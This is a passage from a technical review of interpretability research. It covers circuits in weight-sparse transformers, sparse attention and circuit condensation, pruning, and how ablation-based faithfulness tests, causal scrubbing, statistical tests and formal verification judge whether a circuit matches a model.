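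Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query on ordinary training data. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes across all code.

The circuit's two MLP neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this task uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, the team thinks it might be possible to find such a circuit by following the weights, without any examples of the task. Some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

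### Counting brackets, and two predicted failures

The second circuit determines whether to close a list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up in one value channel, which is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so the head attends to all positions equally and averages this value over the whole context. It writes the average to channel 1249, whose size represents how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 then uses channel 1249 as its query and outputs a signal for `]]` only if the query is large enough.

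An average is an unreliable way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The following invented example assumes that the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.07:

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
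| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the model made them. An unmatched bracket in a comment led it to close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model used only one bracket, and its mistakes varied with the value of channel 1249.

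This is better evidence than a good score on the task, since nobody selected the circuit to reproduce mistakes on long lists. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which the team takes as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. But if many models fail in this way, we can't tell from the failure alone which mechanism caused it. The link to channel 1249 is more specific to this circuit.

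The description also simplifies the model. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, but the team removed that contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check that layer 3 was redundant, they replaced its output with a multiple of layer 2's, which raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted it. They warn that such rescaling can conceal superposition if used freely. The six channels in the description have 283 edges, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so the team doubts that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task.

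Gao and colleagues only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the token that holds the copied name and copies the type from it. The two heads use seven query-key and value channels in total, with 100 edges to the rest of the network.

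### Bridges to a dense model

We can learn little about the dense models people use from a circuit in a specially trained sparse model, unless the two models compute in similar ways. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected them with *bridges*, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder that translates them back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results.

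Besides the usual next-token loss, training penalises errors in translating between the dense and sparse models, in both directions. Training also runs hybrids of the two models. A hybrid might process the text with the first three layers of the dense model, cross a bridge, and finish in the sparse model, or the reverse. Its output should match the dense model's, so each part of the sparse model has to perform roughly the same function as the corresponding part of the dense one. With L layers there are 2ᴸ ways of mixing the models, but training uses only hybrids that cross once.

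They then used the bridges to steer a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model's string-closing circuit, they chose a channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks and measured how much it changed between the two kinds of prompt. The bridge converts this change into a direction in the dense model's activations. Adding this direction while the dense model read a string with double quotation marks steeply raised the probability of a single quotation mark.

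In a second test, the dense model was given `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, whereas `while True` needs a colon. Steering towards "while" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They picked both channels by hand, and steering shows that a direction influences the dense model's answer but doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit to produce it.

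### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model takes one day to train, an equally capable sparse model would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware.

Most of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit the matrix units. The training method also computes gradients for all the weights, including the zeros, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The team expects better software to reduce the inefficiency but argues that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even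 on custom chips.

Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to fully interpret one. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the need to train new models a downside that they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues propose two uses that would avoid the problem. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and look in them for patterns that might recur in larger dense models. The other is to connect a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. OpenAI also hopes to find more efficient ways to train models for interpretability, and cautions that the results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

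### Explaining one weight at a time

If a sparse model's connections are meaningful, we should be able to explain some of them without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on individual MLP weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the tokens where the weight matters. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

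To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function returns true. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

They also compute the *inverse*, which is the same quantity when they restore the weight only where the function returns false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

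Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3440. Restoring the weight where the function is true gives 2.3405, so the recovery is 1 − 0.0005/0.0040 = 0.875. Restoring it elsewhere gives 2.3436, so the inverse is 0.10. The score is 0.875, above the required 0.75. A function that is true at more than half of all tokens doesn't count, because restoring the weight at that many tokens would remove most of the added loss without explaining anything.

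The strictest version of the test requires a weight's average score on ten new samples of text to be reliably high. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied it to the code model of Gao and colleagues, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and to the dense Pythia-70M. The percentages cover nonzero weights only:

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the function | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
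|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The other two models differ in size and training data as well as in sparsity. The share of weights that are reliably explained is about six times as high in Drori's sparse model as in the dense one. Weights with a large effect on the loss were reliably explained more often, including about a quarter of them in the sparse models.

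Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which need none. Some of the failures may be due to the test, because the functions mostly depend on one token or its immediate neighbours and so can't describe, for example, a weight that matters inside an open string. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight contributes.

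### Making attention sparse after training

Other researchers have tried to obtain smaller circuits without training a model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with an ordinary trained model and make its attention sparse. In a normal attention head, every token draws at least a little from every earlier token, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Draye and colleagues multiply each attention weight by a random gate that is 1 with probability

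σ(q · k)

and 0 otherwise, where q is the query of the token that receives information and k is the key of the token that supplies it. The gates therefore depend on the text, unlike those in a circuit mask. Training adjusts the model to minimise the expected number of open gates while its prediction loss stays below a set limit. If the loss exceeds the limit, the method automatically puts more emphasis on prediction. If it falls below, the emphasis shifts to closing gates.

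They applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. At 0.22%, a head connects each token to fewer than one earlier token on average, so most heads retrieve no information most of the time. The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by the effect of replacing each one's activation, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads on tasks such as indirect object identification and Greater-Than. They also needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, where an edge is one token's connection to another through one head. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads instead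 of 61. In most of these 9 heads, each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance, a pattern that researchers already associate with copying.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how features influence each other through attention, which the previous section described as difficult. For circuits made of learned features in GPT-2, the average connection passed through 3.4 times fewer heads after sparse training. Closed gates have exactly zero influence and need no calculation, so the time to analyse a prompt fell from hours to minutes. The MLPs remain as dense as before.

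### Condensing one behaviour

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, goes further and retrains a model to concentrate a single behaviour in a small circuit. The original weights stay frozen, and all the changes go into an *adapter*, a small set of additional trainable weights. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Score every edge between heads, MLPs and the output with a version of EAP-IG.
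2. Remove the 30% of edges with the lowest scores, using resample ablation.
3. Train the adapter so that the circuit's output probabilities match those of the original model.
4. Check the result on new examples. If accuracy on the task has fallen by more than 5 percentage points, or the model has become more than 5% worse at predicting ordinary text, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so the improvement came mainly from changing the weights. The improvement was about 18-fold for both indirect object identification and repeating a sequence, but only 2.7-fold for completing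 Python documentation.

Small circuits allow stricter tests. A circuit of 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets, so a computer can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits, and in 11 of them no smaller subset preserved the behaviour. The comparable circuits from the unmodified models had at least 68 edges, far too many to test every subset.

The circuit belongs to the modified model, which may solve the task differently from the original. Training the adapter to match the original's probabilities instead of the right answers should discourage it from learning a new solution, but Senthil Kumar points out that this constrains only the outputs. The condensed circuits typically gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of 11 comparisons, they also predicted the original model's mistakes better than unmodified circuits with the same number of edges.

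For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit contained 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. A circuit of comparable accuracy in the unmodified model included 25 of the 26, but it contained 61 heads in total. The condensed circuit left out three of the eight backup copying heads, so it is sufficient but not complete.

Another result suggests that the retraining made the computation cleaner. Wang and colleagues had proposed what information certain heads pass on, and Senthil Kumar swapped this information between prompts. If the proposal is right, the answer should change accordingly. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2. The condensed circuit follows the proposed algorithm more closely than GPT-2 does, which makes it easier to understand but less accurate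 as a description of GPT-2.

### When sparse weights do not simplify the circuit

Pruning a trained model does not seem to have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, an image classifier, and then retrained it to recover accuracy. One pruning method removed the smallest weights, and another, Wanda, removed those with the smallest product of weight and input activation. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang trained a mask much like that of Gao and colleagues to find a circuit that reproduces the model's own decisions about whether an image shows that object. Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

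Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but it did not make the circuits smaller. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and circuits in the models pruned with Wanda contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. In a separate comparison, retraining the dense model without pruning also made its circuits larger, by 0.24 points.

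Zhang's circuits do seem to contain weights that matter for predictions about their objects, so a failed search is unlikely to explain the result. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights with Wanda and skipped the retraining, restoring the weights in an object's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions about that object. Restoring the same number of weights from other objects' circuits or from random groups of nodes reversed at most 42%.

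Zhang's results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues partly because the two studies count different things. If ten nodes each connect to ten others, there are 100 edges. Deleting 90% of the edges at random leaves about 10, but possibly just as many nodes to interpret as before. Similarly, Zhang's circuits at 90% sparsity had about 9 times fewer weights but no fewer nodes.

| Study | What becomes sparse | Edges or weights in a circuit | Nodes in a circuit |
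|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All weights, during training | 16 times fewer | – |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention, after training | 5.4 to 97 times fewer | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads |
| Senthil Kumar | One behaviour's edges, after training | 8.1 times fewer on average | 24 heads instead of 61 in one case |
| Zhang | Weights, by pruning after training | About 3 or 9 times fewer | Slightly more |

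The same caution applies to the larger figures for sparse attention. Draye and colleagues cut the total number of attention edges by a factor of about 450 in GPT-2 and 230 in OLMo, so a circuit with 97 times fewer edges includes a larger share of the model's edges than it did before. Their count of heads is more informative because they did not remove any heads from the model, and it shows a smaller but real reduction. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold reduction is also in edges, so it doesn't by itself show that there are fewer nodes to interpret. Some of their circuits are small by either count, such as the string-closing circuit, which has 12 nodes.

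Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise the computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense model has already organised. But when sparsity is introduced can't be the whole explanation, because Draye and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both obtained circuits with fewer heads from models that had already finished training. Both trained the model further, either rewarding it for using fewer connections or forcing a behaviour through the few that remained. Zhang's pruning methods chose weights by size and activity, and the later retraining only had to restore accuracy. Yan and colleagues also found smaller circuits in densely trained models, but they used a factorisation that creates new units instead of keeping the original ones as pruning does.

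The studies also differ in their models, tasks and degree of sparsity. Choosing between two closing brackets may need far fewer nodes than recognising an alligator, and a model that keeps 10% of its weights is still 100 times denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Zhang proposes training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start, which would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the task.

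## What ablation tests of circuits measure

Every circuit size in the previous sections depends on a test of how well the circuit performs with the rest of the network switched off. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's score can change greatly depending on how researchers switch off the rest.

### Six choices behind every score

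Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | What counts as a node | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features |
| Component | What to remove | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | What to put in its place | Zero, a mean, the value on another input, a value disturbed by random noise |
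| Token positions | Where to remove it | Everywhere, or only at the positions the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Which prompt to start from | Destroy the signal in an original prompt, or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set | Which parts to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way. They recommend that researchers match the test to the claim, for example by removing edges at specific token positions if the circuit consists of such edges. Wang and colleagues described their circuit for indirect object identification as a set of edges but tested it by removing nodes. For the other choices, Miller and colleagues think there is often no clearly correct answer.

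### Replacing and restoring activations

Direction and set combine into four tests. The small graph from the first section shows how their results can differ. Its output is 9 on the original prompt (3 from head A and 6 from head B) and 3 on the corrupted one (1 from A and 2 from B). Suppose someone claims that A alone is the circuit:

| Starting prompt | Change | Output if the claim is right | Actual output |
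|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Give A its corrupted value | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Give A its original value | 9 | 9 |
| Original | Give B its corrupted value | 9 | 5 |
| Corrupted | Give B its original value | 3 | 7 |

The claim passes both tests that change A and fails both that change B. B takes A's output as input, so changing A also changes B's output. Restoring A's original value on the corrupted prompt therefore also sends the signal through B, which is supposedly outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit, as in the third row, blocks this path, so the third row tests sufficiency more strictly than the second.

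The first and fourth rows test necessity. In the first, removing A eliminates the behaviour, so by this test the model needs A. If the model needs A, the behaviour should also stay absent in the fourth row as long as A is corrupted, however well everything else works, but two thirds of it returns through B.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can also disagree in real models. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance. But the circuit alone never named the right sport when the rest of the model took its values from a prompt about another athlete. The researchers who found the circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found everything the task requires, so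 this result does not refute them.

### How much of the logit difference survives

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers. For a single prompt, this is

recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (model's logit difference)

A score of 0% means that the circuit favours neither name, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one. A score above 100% means that it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

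Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit recovers 150% and 50%, so its average score is 100%, although it is off by half the model's value on each prompt.

Scores for the indirect object identification circuit also vary widely. Miller and colleagues found that they spanned up to 50 percentage points across just the middle half of the prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and recommend reporting the worst cases too. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit's KL divergence from the model was greatest. Even on ordinary prompts from the original task, the circuits for indirect objects and for completing Python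 documentation sometimes behaved quite differently from the model.

The percentage also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. If the model's differences are 1 and 7 and the circuit's are 3 and 5, the first method gives 4/4, or 100%, while the second gives the average of 300% and 71%, or 186%. Miller and colleagues consider the second method more natural, but a few prompts where the model's difference is close to zero can dominate its average. If the model's difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%, and some of their prompts scored even higher.

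### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues changed the test behind the indirect-object circuit's 87% in several ways while leaving the circuit alone. The figure for edges comes from their summary of the work, a post also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| As published: nodes, mean ablation, specified positions | 87% |
| Edges instead of nodes | Close to 150% |
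| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, clearly so for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges |
| All token positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Mean taken over more prompts | Higher |
| Percentages averaged prompt by prompt | Substantially higher |

Node ablation keeps every edge between two nodes of the circuit, including edges that Wang and colleagues had not listed. Edge ablation also removes the unlisted edges, and the score rises well above 100%, so on balance those edges must have been reducing the preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues find this result the most worrying, because edge ablation at specified positions best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

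The score also depends on the prompts, and was consistently higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first. An average over only about four prompts reproduced the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that a mean over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

These choices can change which circuit a search finds. ACDC had done poorly with resample ablation on the two compiled models, and Miller and colleagues traced this to how the true circuit had been defined. In the model that outputs the fraction of symbols that are x's, one edge carries only each symbol's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling this edge changes nothing, and a search that uses resample ablation correctly leaves it out. But Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, because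 zero ablation does destroy the position information. All three methods recovered the true circuit perfectly after Miller and colleagues defined it by resample ablation and adapted the two competing methods to work on edges.

The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for identifying indirect objects has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If ablated activations are instead replaced with their mean over prompts of the same form, they still carry that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model outputs.

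### What mean ablation leaves out

Researchers disagree about when to use mean ablation. A reader of the post asked whether it was ever more than a way to approximate resampling with less compute. The reply was that resampling takes no more compute, but has its own bias because it pushes the model towards the answer to another prompt. In the sports task, mean-ablating the whole of Pythia-2.8B reduces its accuracy to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Resample ablation lowers this to 0%, because the athlete in the other prompt always plays a different sport.

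Mean ablation can make a circuit look more reliable than it is. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the logit difference, while everything outside it adds 3 on half of the corrupted prompts and subtracts 3 on the other half. The outside contribution averages 0, so under mean ablation the logit difference is always 1 and the circuit always gives the right name. Under resample ablation the difference is 4 or −2, and the circuit is wrong half the time. The average difference is 1 in both cases, so only the accuracy or the spread shows that the circuit's success under mean ablation depends on fixing the outside contribution at its mean.

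The result of mean ablation also depends on which data the mean is taken over. According to the same discussion, a mean over general web text would work much like zero ablation, since it does not preserve what the task's prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues take the mean over all their pretraining data. Their string-closing circuit therefore can't rely on the nodes outside it to signal that a string is open, as it might if the mean came only from prompts with open strings. In this respect their test is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues. But it still holds every outside node at a constant value, so it can't show whether the circuit would still work when those nodes vary as they normally do.

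### Causal scrubbing

A circuit usually comes with a description of what its parts do, and none of the tests so far checks that description. *Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022, tests the circuit and the description together. As Miller and colleagues explain it, the test replaces activations at random with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. This places two conditions on an explanation:

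1. The output must stay the same when the parts outside the circuit take their activations from other inputs.
2. The output must also stay the same when a part inside the circuit takes its activation from another input that agrees on whatever the part supposedly represents.

If a node supposedly detects even numbers, for instance, its activation on 4 should be a perfect substitute for its activation on 18.

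The string-closing circuit shows what the second condition adds. Channel 985 supposedly registers that a string has opened, and channel 460 whether the quotation mark was single or double. If so, replacing channel 985's value with its value from a prompt with the other kind of mark would not change the output. But if channel 985's value were 1.0 after a double mark and 0.8 after a single one, and later parts of the circuit used the difference, the swap would change the output and show that the description was wrong. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit would not reveal the error, because both channels would keep their normal values. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes with separate patching experiments, but their evidence that whole circuits are sufficient and necessary comes from mean ablation.

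Full causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation. One early node may feed several later ones, and the explanation may allow a different substitute for each, so the test treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments for this reason.

Variengien, who co-wrote the study that introduced the indirect-object task, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small prefers the right name. But he concluded that many more paths matter, and that there is no good way to describe them briefly. The measurements were noisy, as was the original model's logit difference, which had a standard deviation of about 30% of its mean.

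### Testing circuits statistically

How good does a score have to be? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgement with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. In their experiments, the circuit had to come out ahead on between 40% and 60% of examples.
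- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on an example is unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: every edge matters. To decide what counts as mattering, they add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge from one of these. An edge of the real circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of the random ones.

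The tests covered six circuits. Two came from compiled models with known circuits. The *induction* circuit continues a repeated sequence. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
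| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some circuits fail tests of minimality by a substantial margin. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much, so the circuit that scores 6 and 2 against the model's 4 and 4 would pass. In both the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit also passes unless the data show a clear violation, so a bad circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss a real violation.

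They also found that the circuits for indirect objects and Greater-Than matched GPT-2 small better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But even a random circuit that large can easily miss an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time. So the result rules out luck but doesn't show that the circuits are complete.

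In tests of necessity, Shi and colleagues found that removing the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts.

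### Different circuits that pass the same tests

More than one circuit in a network may get perfect scores. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* constructs a simple example. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and 0 otherwise. Part v₁ copies x₂, and v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Parts v₄ and v₅ are 1 when the two inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The identical pairs cancel out, so the network always outputs x₂.

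| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ alone | v₂ | v₄ | v₂ and v₄ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the other parts set to zero, v₁ alone reproduces the network's output on every input. The circuit made up of v₂ and v₄ does too, although it has no part in common with the first. Each circuit is also necessary, because removing either one from the full network leaves an output that is always 0. Tests of sufficiency and necessity therefore can't distinguish the two circuits, and the smaller size of v₁ doesn't make it the more accurate explanation.

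In the same network, a search that tests removing one part at a time can stop too early. The circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃ works, and removing any one of the three breaks it, so the search would keep them all. But v₁ also works on its own, so v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

In trained models, circuit searches can give different results on different runs or data. When Bhaskar and colleagues changed the random seed, Edge Pruning found circuits for the same task that performed equally well but shared only some of their edges. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes EAP-IG's circuits. Such variation alone can't show whether the model has several adequate circuits or the search is picking up chance features of the data.

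### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues address the dependence on data by keeping only the parts that a search finds reliably. In their experiments on images, they delete each example with probability 0.6 and run the search on what remains. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep a part in the circuit only if they are confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time.

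This leads to a guarantee. If someone adds one example to the dataset, it can affect only the runs that keep it, which are 40% of the total. A part that appeared in more than 95% of runs will therefore still appear in more than 55%, a majority. With a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, *r* changes can affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the runs, so the majority is safe for up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

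changes, where a change means adding, removing or replacing an example. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change, with 99.9% confidence. The largest value that Anani and colleagues report is 59. At the same threshold this requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, so the dataset has to be large enough for the search to work with a hundredth of it.

Anani and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the procedure will make the same decision about the part after the change. This does not follow in general. Suppose a search selects a part unless one particular example is present. Without the example, every run selects the part. Adding the example lowers this to 60% of runs, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would now leave the part out.

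The guarantee does not depend on the size of the model, because the procedure only runs an existing search many times. Anani and colleagues applied it to standard image classifiers and GPT-2 small, and reusing stored computations kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges and an ordinary EAP-IG circuit kept 30%, and both had 100% accuracy.

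However, a stable circuit need not be faithful. A search that ignored the data and always returned the same hundred edges would be perfectly stable. The accuracy figures for images don't establish faithfulness either. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full classifier recognised 7% of the objects and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits were not doing what the model does. Anani and colleagues scored each circuit only on images of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would get a perfect score.

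### Proving that a circuit matches the model

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a guarantee about a circuit's faithfulness, whereas an ordinary test only compares the circuit and the model on a sample of inputs. The method joins the two into one larger network that receives a single input and produces both outputs. A *verifier*, a program that proves mathematical statements about networks, then proves that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance on any input within a small distance of the given examples. A similar construction lets the verifier prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance when the removed parts are replaced with any values they could take on inputs in a chosen region.

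They tested this on four small image networks. The next table compares circuits from ordinary searches, which checked only the sampled images, with circuits that passed the verifier's check at every step. "Robust" means the match held for all inputs in the neighbourhood.

| Task | Parts in network | Ordinary circuit | Robust | Verified circuit | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
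| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 15.8 parts | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 29.6 parts | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 6.8 parts | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust by construction and only slightly larger. The ordinary searches took less than a second. Circuits that researchers had found with zero or mean ablation were also fragile. Only 33% to 63% of them still matched the model when the removed parts could take other realistic values.

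The guarantee for each circuit covers only inputs close to three images of one kind, and "matching" allows the score for the right digit to differ by up to 2. For the digits, "close" meant that each input value could change by up to 0.01. Widening this range to 0.05 increased the verified circuits to an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons, so very few neurons were left out.

Proving that a circuit has no unnecessary parts by testing them one at a time requires a further assumption, that adding parts never breaks a working circuit. This assumption fails in the toy network, where adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the circuit. The paper proves that the assumption holds when the verifier covers both the inputs and the replacement values, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. This last condition is strong, because the activations in one layer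 constrain those in the next.

Scale is the other obstacle. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 times as many. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but transformers are still very hard to verify.

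## When pruning produces a circuit the model does not use

Researchers use ablation to test a circuit after a search has found it, but the search itself can introduce a problem. Training a mask to lower the task loss can select parts that perform the task in a way the full network does not.

### Masks over random weights

The clearest examples come from untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze small image classifiers at their random initial weights and trained only a mask over those weights. Masking raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, no better than guessing, to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the best masks reached 65.4%.

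Removing weights also weakens the signal that passes through each layer. Zhou and colleagues compensated by scaling up the remaining weights. If a layer kept a quarter of its weights, they multiplied those by 4. This raised accuracy on digits to 97.8%, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. For the deepest photograph classifier, it raised accuracy from 65.3% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% with trained weights.

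Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues obtained similar results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They gave every weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores with the straight-through estimator. Their best mask kept 20.6 million random weights and recognised 73.3% of the photographs, the same as a standard network with 21.8 million trained weights. The larger network from which they took the random weights reaches 78.1% when trained normally.

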